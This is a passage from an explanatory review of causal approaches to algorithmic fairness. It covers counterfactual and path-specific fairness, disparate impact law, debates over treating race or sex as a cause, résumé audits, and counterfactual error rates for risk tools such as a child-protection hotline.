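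A tool may need to use a proxy to remove the proxy's influence. Suppose speaking another language at home lowers an applicant's score on a hiring test by 8 points, for reasons unrelated to the job. A tool that uses only the test score, X, keeps this penalty. If P is 1 for these applicants and 0 for others, the adjusted score X + 8P cancels the penalty, so changing an applicant's home language would no longer change the result. Other effects of ethnicity on the test score remain, which the benevolent view allows.

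The problem of the two insurers also remains, because their recorded data could be identical. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even after someone has marked the resolving variables, we cannot always tell from such data whether the best possible predictor discriminates through an unjustified path.

### How a cut-off can widen a gap

Most of these definitions apply to scores as well as decisions, but a fair score does not guarantee a fair decision. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company that used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. It builds a tool that predicts hiring from gender alone. The most accurate scores are 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. With a cut-off of 0.5, the company hires every man and no women, which widens the gap in hiring rates from 2 percentage points to 100.

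The example is extreme because everyone of the same gender has the same score. In less extreme cases, the gap in selection rates depends on how many people score near the cut-off. Suppose women's scores are spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55 and men's between 0.47 and 0.57. A cut-off of 0.5 then selects 50% of the women and 70% of the men. If the scores were spread over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, the same 0.02 difference in scores would change the selection rate by only about 2 percentage points. A cut-off can also hide a difference in scores. If every woman scored 0.6 and every man scored 0.9, the company would hire everyone.

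Plecko and Bareinboim measure how far the cut-off moves each person from their score, R. For a cut-off t, this "margin complement" is 1 − R for people with scores of at least t and −R for everyone else. In the hiring example, it is 0.49 for each man and −0.49 for each woman, and the difference accounts for 98 of the 100 points. The remaining 2 points were already in the hiring data. An auditor can split the direct, indirect and spurious effects in the same way to tell how much of each the cut-off added.

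### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Two ideas in US employment law resemble these definitions. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Courts often ask whether the characteristic was a "but-for" cause, meaning that the employer would have decided differently if the person had been of another sex and nothing else had changed. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral, such as a written test, harms one group more than another. An employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it, which is called business necessity.

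Plecko and Bareinboim (2022) place disparate treatment and disparate impact at opposite ends of a range. They regard the ban on disparate treatment, which forbids a direct effect of the characteristic on the decision, as the minimum requirement. The strictest ban on disparate impact forbids any effect, direct or indirect. Business necessity then determines which causal paths are exempt. At Berkeley, a direct effect of gender on admission would be unlawful treatment, but the indirect effect through choice of department would be acceptable if the law allowed the university to rely on that choice.

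*Mind the Gap* proposes dividing business necessity into two kinds. Under the "weak" kind, a score may reproduce a gap that already exists in the outcome, but a cut-off may not add to it. Under the "strong" kind, the cut-off may widen the gap. In the hiring example, if the law exempted the path from gender to hiring, the weak standard would still forbid the extra 98 points. These categories are proposals to regulators, and the choice between them could matter more in practice than small improvements to the score.

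The definitions match the law only loosely. A disparate-impact claim concerns the effect of an employer's practice on a group. In a 2015 housing case, *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project*, the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show that the defendant's policy caused the disparity. Comparing outcomes with and without a decision tool tests for that causal link more directly than imagining an applicant of another race.

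Counterfactual fairness can also require something the law forbids. In the college example, the fair policy was a pass mark of 50 for one group and 60 for the other. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race or sex. An employer with a test like the college's could not add 10 points to the scores of one racial group, but it could look for a test that depends less on schooling.

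In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. His executive order left in place the disparate-impact provisions that Congress added to Title VII in 1991, so workers could still bring claims themselves.

### Is this just equal selection rates?

If U has the same distribution in both groups, a college that admits everyone with U of at least 60 will admit the same share of each group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) generalize this point in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*. They prove that if background factors are independent of group membership, counterfactually fair predictions have the same distribution in every group. They also argue for the converse, that a developer can turn any predictor with equal selection rates into a counterfactually fair one by declaring its output to be the background factor.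 Changing a person's group then changes neither the declared background factor nor the prediction.

Silva accepts the first result for the simplest diagram but not in general. A counterfactually fair predictor may use facts that differ between groups without being caused by group membership, so selection rates can also differ. Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness also have no simple connection to equal selection rates.

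Silva rejects the converse, because renaming a number does not make it a cause. Suppose half of each group passes a test. Perhaps everyone would have got the same result had they belonged to the other group, or perhaps everyone's result would have been reversed. Selection rates are equal in both cases, but only the first is counterfactually fair.

Silva's counterexample uses normally distributed scores, which the tool adjusts to have the same average and spread in each group. The adjusted scores give equal selection rates at any cut-off. Whether a person would have kept the same adjusted score in the other group depends on the correlation between the score they got and the score they would have got. Nobody can measure that correlation, because each person has only one of the two scores. In the college example the adjustment works, because bad schools lower every student's score by exactly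 10 points. It would fail if they lowered some students' scores by 20 points and left others unchanged.

Nilforoshan and colleagues had already shown that equal selection rates do not imply counterfactual fairness when the causal model is given in advance. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge this, and their own result is for a developer who is free to choose the model. Silva is therefore right that the standards differ. But a company that draws its own causal diagram could present almost any tool with equal selection rates as counterfactually fair. Experiments might not expose this, because Kusner and colleagues concede that the equations behind counterfactuals are "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable.

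### Can a fair policy be worse for everyone?

Nilforoshan and colleagues object to the consequences of these definitions. They consider a college with a fixed number of places and a set of people who all want more students to graduate. These people may also want more students from an underrepresented group, to differing degrees. A policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if another policy fits the same number of places and every one of them prefers it. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, policies satisfying counterfactual or path-specific fairness are dominated in this sense for almost every possible population.

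An undominated policy ranks applicants within each group by their chance of graduating and admits from the top down, with one cut-off per group. The number of places and one fairness condition together determine the cut-offs. Any further fairness condition would hold only by coincidence, and a small change in the population would break it.

In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, the best counterfactually fair policy was a lottery. The college knew only race and test score, and race affected scores by different amounts for different people. Under any policy, some combination of race and score has the highest chance of admission. Counterfactual fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance over all the scores that those applicants might have had in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every chance in it is the maximum, so everyone in the other group must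 also have the highest chance. Repeating the argument from the other group shows that all applicants must have the same chance. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

The college with S = U − 10 can avoid the lottery because the effect of group is the same for everyone. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention this exception, in which race shifts every score by a constant and cut-offs that differ by the same constant are fair. They expect such cases to be rare, which is plausible because bad schools are unlikely to lower every student's score by exactly 10 points.

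Silva answers complaints of this kind in a note that does not name Nilforoshan and colleagues. Silva argues that counterfactual fairness selects the information a prediction may use, and that the college can add other goals when it turns predictions into decisions, such as reserving some places for students from poor families. Anyone who expects the definition alone to solve allocation problems has, in Silva's words, "seriously misunderstood it". This reply works only for people who are satisfied with fair predictions. If the final decisions must also be counterfactually fair, the theorem still applies, whatever goals the college adds.

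The theorem has two limits. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, so the problem is not unique to causal definitions. The theorem also covers only people who judge a policy by its diversity and the number of graduates it produces. Someone who believes that applicants have a right not to lose a place because of race might accept fewer graduates to protect that right, but it is harder to see why they would want a lottery, which ignores preparation.

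### When the diagram is wrong

All of these verdicts depend on an assumed causal diagram. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball et al., 2019) examines one possible error in the diagram, an omitted common cause of two variables. Suppose a model of law school applicants assumes that college grades affect admission test scores but leaves out motivation, which raises both. The estimated effect of grades on test scores will then include some of the effect of motivation. As a result, the model will miscalculate how much an applicant's test score would change if their race were different, and a predictor that looked fair may be unfair.

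Their method sets a limit on how strongly the hidden influences on grades and test scores might be correlated, then searches for the largest violation of counterfactual fairness within that limit. Experts judge whether a correlation that strong is plausible. Even with strong confounding, predictors designed to be counterfactually fair lost less fairness than predictors that used all the data, or all of it except the protected characteristics. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test leaves the arrows between the recorded variables unchanged, so it cannot detect an arrow that is missing or points the wrong way.

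Two analyses of ProPublica's COMPAS data show how much the arrows in a causal diagram matter. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim assume a diagram in which race can affect the score directly and through criminal history. They compare white defendants with everyone else and find a direct effect of race on the COMPAS score but no clear direct effect on reoffending. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) compare African-American defendants with everyone else. They use an algorithm to search for diagrams that fit the data, then narrow them down with background knowledge. The diagram they settle on has no path from race to the score, either directly or through criminal history.

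With that diagram, COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race by construction. Yet the share of defendants with scores above 5 was about 25 percentage points higher among African-American defendants than among others. Rho and colleagues attribute the whole gap to a spurious effect through unrecorded factors, which might include where people live. They argue that a spurious effect can be unfair even when nobody knows exactly what causes it. If their diagram is right, COMPAS shows that a counterfactually fair score can come with very unequal selection rates. But the diagram excludes any effect of race on the score through a person's record, which could arise, for example, from where police patrol.

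Rho and colleagues use partial identification, which gives a range of values for each effect that are compatible with the data and the diagram, rather than a single number. For race, the range for the spurious effect was 23 to 28 points. For sex, the range for the indirect effect was roughly 20 points wide and included zero. These ranges show uncertainty that a single estimate would leave out, but they do not cover the possibility that the diagram is wrong.

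In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) illustrate that uncertainty by applying three standard algorithms for finding causal diagrams to the same public dataset, Adult, which is often used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Algorithm | What its diagram contained |
|---|---|
| PC | A direct path from sex to income, and others through marital status, type of employer and working hours |
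| GES | A direct path from sex to income, and no path from race |
| FCI | A definite path to income from marital status, but none from race, sex or age |

FCI left the direction of many arrows open, so the lack of a definite path from sex does not mean that sex has no effect. The dataset also does not record factors such as discrimination or inherited wealth, so none of the algorithms could include them.

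Zanna and colleagues propose that auditors attach a "Causal Card" to each claim about fairness. The card would list the diagrams the auditors considered and the assumptions that matter most, and state whether the claim holds across plausible alternatives. It would also allow "unresolved" as a finding. An auditor who had used only GES could then report finding no path from race to income in this dataset, without claiming that race has no effect on what people earn.

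## Can race or sex be treated as a cause?

The causal diagrams in the previous section have different arrows, but they all include race or sex as a variable that an analyst can change while the rest of the diagram stays in place. Some critics think this is a mistake. If they are right, the question of whether a college would have admitted an applicant if she had been white may have no clear answer, however good the data are.

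An older, practical objection came from the statistician Paul Holland, who argued that a cause has to be something that could be a treatment in an experiment, and no experimenter can change a person's race. But experimenters can change the signs of race that other people see. In a 1984 sketch on *Saturday Night Live*, for example, Eddie Murphy put on white make-up to find out how New Yorkers would treat him as a white man. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, accepts that such methods get around the practical problem but objects that they reduce race to its outward signs, such as skin colour.

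### The objection

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set out the objection, which they go on to reject, as an argument with three premises:

1. An employer directly discriminates against a person by race only if her race causes the employer to treat her worse.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if an analyst can change it separately from the other variables.
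3. Race partly consists of those other variables, so an analyst cannot change it separately.

It follows that causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

The second premise is modularity, which requires that a model's equations describe separate mechanisms, so that changing one leaves the others as they were. In the Berkeley example, one equation gives an applicant's choice of department from their sex, M = f(A), and another gives the admission decision from sex and department, D = g(A, M). Changing A in the second equation alone gives the direct effect, but this makes sense only if the two mechanisms are separate.

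The third premise comes from a constructivist view of race. Kohler-Hausmann argues that slavery, colonization, immigration law and segregation created the racial categories Americans now use. On this view, where people live, which schools they attend and how others treat them are part of what it means to be black in the United States, rather than effects of a physical trait.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, use religion to distinguish causal relations from what philosophers call constitutive ones. A thrown rock causes a window to break, but going to Mass is part of being Catholic, as hydrogen is part of water. If a causal diagram treated Mass as an effect of being Catholic, an analyst could model what would happen if every Catholic went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, assuming that being Catholic kept its meaning and all its other effects.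 But changing the practice in this way would make it a different religion, and nobody knows how employers would treat its members.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex. More men than women apply to study mathematics, and people tend to think of it as a male subject. If this is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman, then sex would mean something else in a world where both sexes applied equally often. They doubt that we can learn from admissions in that world whether a university discriminates in ours.

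They also argue that treating sex as a bare trait leaves out what makes sex discrimination wrong. An admissions officer might reject people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This would be irrational and unkind, but unlike women, people with attached earlobes do not face similar treatment in the rest of their lives.

The earlobe example shows why an effect of sex on admission matters more than an effect of earlobes, but not that the effect of sex is undefined. The argument about meaning is stronger, although it depends on how large a change the analyst imagines. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that one Catholic can skip Mass and still be Catholic. Similarly, one woman can apply to study mathematics without changing what it means to be a woman. The argument is therefore weaker against a question about one applicant than against a question about a society where men and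 women make the same choices.

### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

The most common reply, which Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011, is to study the perception of race instead of race itself. The analyst imagines changing nothing about the applicant. The change happens to the decision-maker, who sees the applicant as a member of one group or the other. For a prosecutor reading a file with case information X, the effect is

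E[D(A=black, X) − D(A=white, X)],

where A is now the race that the prosecutor perceives and D = 1 means filing charges.

Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022) build on this idea in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, stressing that the analyst must say when the perception occurs. The analyst can hold constant anything settled before that moment, but later variables may be mediators.

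Suppose a company interviews 100 men and 100 women with equally good résumés. Biased interviewers give high marks to 60 of the men and 40 of the women, and the company hires everyone with a high mark. If an analyst assumes that sex is perceived at the final decision, they compare men and women with the same marks and find no effect of perceived sex. If they assume it is perceived when the résumés are first read, they cannot hold the marks constant, because interviewers give them later, and the effect is 20 percentage points.

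Choosing a later moment lets the analyst adjust for more facts, which makes unmeasured confounding less likely, but the analysis then misses any earlier discrimination. That suits a lawsuit, which is usually about what one employer did, but is less suitable for studying how discrimination at school affected an applicant's chances.

The reply also needs an account of what a perception of race includes. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider studies that compare black and white defendants with the same criminal record and income. If seeing a defendant as black also leads a prosecutor to assume things about his record or income, holding these constant removes part of the effect of the perception. An analyst may still want to hold the record constant on the grounds that prosecutors can fairly act on it, but this is a moral judgement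 that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend.

### Taking race apart

Sen and Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks". An experimenter cannot change the whole bundle but can change one element, such as a name or a neighbourhood. As Mossé and colleagues describe the proposal, racial discrimination occurs if any element causes worse treatment. This definition may be too broad. If work history is one of the elements, an employer who prefers experienced applicants would be discriminating by race.

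Changing one element may also change what the others mean. Mossé and colleagues imagine an experiment that sends out so many résumés from people called Jamal that employers in the city change their minds about how common the name is among black people. This problem can usually be ignored in a small experiment, but not in a large policy change.

Mossé and colleagues prefer to describe race and its elements in two separate models. They give the example of a bird trained to peck at red objects. In one model, the bird pecks because an object is red, and in a more detailed one, it pecks because the object is crimson. Painting a red object blue always changes its exact shade too, but redness still causes the pecking. The two models agree as long as every change from a shade of red to a shade of blue has the same effect on the bird, a condition called causal consistency.

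In the same way, race could be a general description of a person's appearance, ancestry, name, education and social position. Changing someone's race would then mean changing enough of these details that the general description changes too. An experiment with two résumés would measure an effect of race if

P(callback given do(race 1)) − P(callback given do(race 2)) = P(callback given do(résumé 1)) − P(callback given do(résumé 2)),

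where "do" means that the experimenter sets the value and a callback is an invitation to interview.

This answers the second premise, because modularity only has to hold within each model. But the equation depends on causal consistency, which is much less likely to hold for race than for the bird. An experimenter could change the name on a résumé from Greg to Jamal, or the university from Harvard to Howard, a historically black university. If the first change lowered the callback rate by 3 percentage points and the second by 8, race would have no single effect, and someone would have to decide how to combine the two numbers. Mossé and colleagues accept this and say that whether race works as a cause is largely an empirical question.

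The two-level model also leaves open which details should change. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that had fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would not have fired, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Mossé and colleagues argue that their method makes such choices explicit, but agree that the choices are partly moral.

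### Studying circumstances instead

Another response is to study the circumstances that disadvantage people, without asking what race causes. Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, recommend measuring conditions that many people share, such as school funding or pollution in an area. A postcode is only a label for these conditions, and they point out that a government can improve the schools in a postcode but not the postcode itself.

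In census data for California, the median annual income of black women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. Among white women in one US health system that used the same breast-screening guideline everywhere, the average age at first screening was more than three years higher in poor areas than in rich ones. An analysis by race and sex alone would miss both differences. However, neither comparison shows how much the area itself matters, since people with higher incomes can afford to live in better areas.

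This approach is useful because it concerns changes that someone could make, such as raising school funding, but it cannot replace a test for discrimination. If a black applicant and a white applicant grew up on the same street and went to the same school, their shared circumstances cannot explain why an employer chose only one of them.

### What résumé audits measure

Experiments with résumés test for this kind of unequal treatment directly. In a 2004 study that Mossé and colleagues describe, Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly gave résumés black-sounding or white-sounding names and sent them to employers. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, and better qualifications increased callbacks more for those résumés than for ones with black-sounding names.

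Because the names were assigned at random, the résumés under each kind of name were equally good on average. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a name on callbacks, which is well defined under any account of what race is. Calling it an effect of race requires an argument about what employers infer from the name. Mossé and colleagues cite evidence that a name can also change how readers interpret a person's home town, university or work experience. Rahmattalabi and Xiang add that changing the postcode instead would have produced a different result.

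An auditor can run the same test on a language model that scores résumés. A human recruiter might notice two identical résumés, but the auditor can give a model the same résumé under both names and see both scores. For once, both potential outcomes are observable, apart from random variation in the model's answers, which the auditor can reduce by repeating the test. If N is the name on the résumé, the average effect is

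E[R(N=Jamal, X) − R(N=Greg, X)].

This is the effect of a signal on a score. The effect of the tool on hiring is a comparison of decisions with and without it, E[D(Z=1) − D(Z=0) given A = a], where D = 1 now means that the employer hires the applicant. The two can point in opposite directions, as in these invented figures for an employer with equal numbers of black and white applicants:

| | Effect of a black-sounding name on the score | White applicants hired | Black applicants hired | Gap (points) |
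|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters without a tool | No score | 10% | 6% | 4 |
| Tool that ignores names but penalizes gaps in employment | 0 | 10% | 4% | 6 |
| Tool that marks down black-sounding names slightly | −2 out of 100 | 10% | 8% | 2 |

The first tool passes the name test but widens the hiring gap, because more black applicants in this example have breaks in their employment. The second tool narrows the gap despite failing the test, because the recruiters it replaces were more biased. An employer would still have good reason to remove the second tool's penalty on names. The name test helps find such faults, but it cannot show whether introducing a tool made hiring more or less equal.

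Audits of tools already in use can examine real applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes a 2026 study of 4 million applications from 3.4 million people to 150 employers. One company's tool labelled every application "recommend" or "do not recommend". The researchers used the four-fifths rule, which flags a job as a concern if the tool recommends one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most recommended group. They found that 26% of black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for jobs where the tool failed this test for their group. If the tool had recommended these groups at the same rate as the most recommended group, 40,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

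The researchers found no such problem when they pooled all the jobs. A tool can look fair on average even if it often recommends black applicants for warehouse work and rarely for finance.

This kind of audit can detect a penalty for employment gaps, which a name test would miss. But real applicants also differ in their qualifications, so the difference in recommendation rates is not the effect of a name. Stanford HAI writes that the tools increase racial bias, but recommendation rates cannot show an increase unless we also know whom the employers would have chosen without the tools.

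### Equal records or adjusted records

A name test compares two people with identical records. *Mutatis Mutandis* (Álvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) calls this a *ceteris paribus* ("all else equal") comparison. The alternative, used in counterfactual fairness, is a *mutatis mutandis* comparison, which first adjusts the records for the effects that race or sex has already had on them.

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, give the example of a woman whose loan application a bank refuses. The bank looks only at her salary of 35,000 and her account balance of 7,048. Suppose it lends to anyone with a salary of at least 40,000 and a balance of at least 10,000. Alvarez and Ruggieri assume in their causal model that gender affects both salary and balance, and they estimate that as a man she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852.

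| | Salary | Balance | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 35,000 | 7,048 | Refuse |
| A man with an equal record | 35,000 | 7,048 | Refuse |
| A man with the adjusted record | 50,796 | 13,852 | Lend |

Compared with the man in the second row, she has no evidence of discrimination. Compared with the man in the third row, she does.

The equal comparison tests whether the bank applies its rule in the same way to men and women. The adjusted comparison tests whether the rule passes on a disadvantage that began elsewhere, perhaps with a woman's employer. Passing on such a disadvantage is closer to what European law calls indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact. The bank could try to justify its rule as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, perhaps by arguing that a woman has to repay the loan from the salary she actually earns.

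Courts usually want evidence of a pattern, so a single pair of applicants is not enough. A method called situation testing finds a number of women and men with records like the applicant's and compares how often the bank refused each group. The adjusted version looks for men with records like those of her modelled male counterpart. Álvarez and Ruggieri tried both on the law school data that Kusner and colleagues had used, with an invented admissions rule based on grades and test scores. With 50 people in each comparison group, they counted these possible cases of discrimination:

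| | Equal records | Adjusted records |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white applicants | 61 (1.7%) | 337 (9.6%) |
| Women | 229 (2.4%) | 253 (2.7%) |

The choice of comparison matters much more for race than for gender because race has a larger effect on grades and test scores in the model.

Álvarez and Ruggieri present the adjusted comparison as a response to Kohler-Hausmann. It avoids assuming that the loan applicant would have had the same salary if she were a man. But the model still changes her gender while keeping its other equations fixed, so it relies on the modularity that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

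The adjusted record also depends on the assumed diagram, as the verdicts on COMPAS did. *Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) simulates two credit officers who assess the same 300 people from a German dataset. Only the first officer's model has an arrow from gender directly to credit risk. The first officer approves 24% of the women and 83% of the men, while the second approves 44% and 61%. They disagree about 65 applicants. Both models are only slightly better than guessing at telling good borrowers from bad ones, and they are almost equally accurate, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer either.

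## How can errors be compared when past decisions shaped the outcomes?

Adjusting a person's record for the effects of race or sex can deny help to someone who needs it. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) imagine a girl who is likely to fail an exam because her parents and earlier teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. As a boy she would probably have passed, so a tool that used her adjusted record might not offer her a tutor. Coston and colleagues instead leave her sex unchanged and vary the decision. They ask whether she would fail without a tutor, and whether the tool identifies such students equally often among girls and boys.

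School records are not enough to answer this directly, because they show only how students did with whatever help they got. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data for judging a new system come from the same decisions people hope to improve.

### Hidden outcomes and changed outcomes

A decision can prevent anyone from observing an outcome. When a court detains a defendant, no one learns whether that person would have missed court, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called this the *selective labels* problem, where a "label" is the recorded outcome that a tool learns to predict. Medical researchers had earlier described a related problem, verification bias. Doctors order a definitive test mostly for patients they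 suspect of having a disease, so a study of tested patients can give a wrong estimate of how well a prediction works for everyone else. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects the two problems in research on predicting heart attacks.

Whether an outcome is observed may depend on more than one person. Liu and colleagues point out that in bail cases, the judge sets an amount and the defendant then pays it or stays in jail. Whether the data include a defendant's behaviour on release therefore depends partly on whether the defendant has money.

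A decision can also change an outcome. Suppose a caseworker visits a family and arranges childcare, and this prevents harm to the child. The record correctly shows no harm, but a tool that had flagged the child now seems to have raised a false alarm. Nothing in the child's file shows that the visit prevented harm, so this problem is harder to notice than a hidden outcome, which leaves a gap in the data.

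A tool that learns from such files will rate similar families as low-risk because the families in the files did well. If the agency then stops visiting these families, the harm will return.

Old records can mislead in the other direction too. In *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson (2018) coined the term "zombie predictions" for risk scores based on data from before a bail reform. Suppose 20% of released defendants used to miss court, and a county starts sending text reminders that prevent a quarter of the missed dates. The rate falls to 15%, but a tool trained on the old records still predicts 20%, and judges may detain people whom a reminder would have brought to court.

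Past help can make a tool underestimate the risk people would face without that help, and new help can make a tool overestimate the risk that remains. An evaluator therefore has to specify what "no action" includes. In this county, Y(0) should be the outcome for a defendant released with reminders.

### Counterfactual error rates

Coston and colleagues redefine the usual group metrics by replacing the recorded outcome Y with Y(0), the outcome without the decision. If R = 1 means that the tool flags a person, then

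counterfactual true positive rate = P(R = 1 given Y(0) = 1)

counterfactual false positive rate = P(R = 1 given Y(0) = 0).

The counterfactual true positive rate is the share of people in need of help whom the tool flags, and the counterfactual false positive rate is the share of people not in need whom it flags. A score is counterfactually calibrated if, among people with a score of r, a share close to r would have the bad outcome without the decision. These measures are different from Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness, which is based on hypothetically changing a person's group.

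The difference from recorded error rates can be large. In this invented example, an agency has records on two groups of 1,000 people, and its past help worked more often for people in the first group or reached more of them:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would come to harm without help | 300 | 300 |
| Flagged by the tool, out of these 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged people for whom past help prevented harm | 150 | 50 |
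| People who came to harm | 150 | 250 |
| Flagged people who came to harm | 50 | 150 |
| Recorded true positive rate | 33% | 60% |
| Counterfactual true positive rate | 67% | 67% |

The tool finds two-thirds of the people in need in each group, yet in the records it appears much worse at finding them in the first group. The recorded false positive rates are also wrong. If the tool also flags 100 of the 700 people in each group who would have been fine anyway, the counterfactual rate is 14% in both groups. The recorded rates are 29% and 20%, because everyone who was saved by help is counted as a false positive.

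An auditor who trusted the recorded rates might ask the developer to close the gap. The developer could flag 40 more of the people in the first group who came to harm, which would raise that group's recorded rate to 60% and its counterfactual rate to 80%, while the second group's counterfactual rate stayed at 67%. Alternatively, the developer could remove flags at random from the second group until its recorded rate fell to 33%, which would lower its counterfactual rate to 37%. Either change would create a disparity in counterfactual rates, favouring the group that had already benefited more from help.

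*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) gives an example of how this problem affects decisions. A school district gives tutors to 60% of the minority students who need one and 40% of the majority students who need one. It then adopts a tool that satisfies equalized odds on the recorded outcomes. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of the students who failed and 10% of those who passed.

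Suppose tutoring always works. Among minority students who need a tutor, 60% had one and passed, and the other 40% had none and failed. The tool flags 10% of students like the first group and 80% of students like the second, so it flags 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 80%, or 38%, overall. The same calculation for the majority gives 52%. If the district gives tutors to exactly the students the tool flags, the chance that a student in need gets a tutor falls from 60% to 38% for the minority and rises from 40% to 52% for the majority. Mishler and colleagues find that minority students end up worse off whenever tutoring works for more than half of those who would otherwise fail.

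### When do the two kinds of parity coincide?

Coston and colleagues prove that if a recorded metric is equal across groups, the counterfactual version is equal only under an exact balance condition. For base rates, the idea fits in one equation. The recorded rate of harm in group a is

P(Y = 1 given A = a) = P(Y(0) = 1 given A = a) − E[D × (Y(0) − Y(1)) given A = a].

The last term is the share of the group that past decisions saved from harm, minus the share that those decisions harmed. Two groups with the same recorded rate have the same baseline rate only if this term is also the same for both.

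Equalized odds needs more. Coston and colleagues give a set of conditions that would be enough: 

- The groups have the same rate of harm, both as recorded and without help. 
- People with the same label and the same Y(0) are equally likely to get help whatever their group. 
- The combination of label, help and outcome under help is unrelated to group. 

These conditions fail if an agency investigates black families more readily than white families at the same risk, or if its services work better for one group. The two kinds of parity could still coincide if the differences happened to cancel, but there is no reason to expect that.

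Coston and colleagues illustrate the danger with 100,000 simulated people in two groups with the same baseline risk. Treatment reduces the risk by 90%, and 71% of one group and 40% of the other receive it. At first, people who would come to harm without treatment have an average score of 0.50 in both groups. After a standard method is used to equalize errors on the recorded outcomes, their average falls to 0.42 in the group that got more treatment and 0.36 in the group that got less. The adjusted scores therefore understate need in both groups, and more so in the group that got less treatment.

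Coston and colleagues did not repeat this test on their real child-protection hotline data because the base rates and error rates there were already similar for black and white families. The simulation therefore shows that a fairness adjustment can create a gap, but not how often this happens in practice.

Demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups, avoids this problem because it does not depend on outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) excludes it from the analysis for this reason.

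### Estimating outcomes that nobody recorded

To calculate a counterfactual error rate, an evaluator needs an estimate of Y(0) for people who received help. Coston and colleagues use a *doubly robust* estimator, which combines two models. One, μ(X), predicts the risk of harm without help, using only people who went without it. The other, π(X), predicts the chance that someone with case information X receives help. For each person, the evaluator calculates

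φ = μ(X) + [(1 − D) / (1 − π(X))] × [Y − μ(X)].

The first term is the predicted risk, and the rest corrects for error in that prediction. For people who got help, 1 − D is zero, so φ is just the predicted risk. For people who went without, the correction is the prediction error, Y − μ(X), divided by 1 − π(X). This division gives more weight to people who went without help when most people like them received it, because each of them represents many similar people who received help.

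Suppose 100 families have identical files. The agency helped 75 of them, and 10 of the other 25 came to harm. If the files contain everything relevant, the baseline risk is 10/25, or 40%. If the risk model wrongly predicts 20%, its prediction is too low by 20 points on average for the 25 families without help. Each of these families has a weight of 1/(1 − 0.75), or 4, so together they represent all 100. The correction therefore adds 20 points to the prediction, and the average of φ is 40%, which matches the baseline risk.

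Now suppose the risk model is right but the decision model gives a 50% chance of help instead of 75%. The weights are wrong, but the errors they multiply average zero, so the correction is zero and the answer is still 40%. The method fails only when both models are wrong:

| Predicted risk without help | Predicted chance of help | Average of φ |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (right) | 75% (right) | 40% |
| 20% (wrong) | 75% (right) | 40% |
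| 40% (right) | 50% (wrong) | 40% |
| 20% (wrong) | 50% (wrong) | 30% |

The remaining error depends on the product of the two models' errors, which is much smaller than either error when both are small. Mishler and colleagues use this to show that flexible machine-learning models can give precise estimates of error rates even though they learn slowly from data.

The error rates then follow from averages within each group:

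counterfactual true positive rate = average of R × φ / average of φ

counterfactual false positive rate = average of R × (1 − φ) / average of (1 − φ).

A doubly robust method protects against a badly fitted model, but it still assumes no unmeasured confounding because both of its models use the same files. The name can therefore lead readers to trust the method too much.

### A test on a child-protection hotline

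Coston and colleagues tried the method on more than 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decided whether to "screen in" each call, which means opening an investigation. The records held over 1,000 facts per call, and the outcome was whether someone called about the family again within six months. Earlier work had predicted whether the county would remove the child from home. Coston and colleagues could not use that outcome to measure the risk if the county did not investigate, because removals appear in the data only for families that the county investigated.

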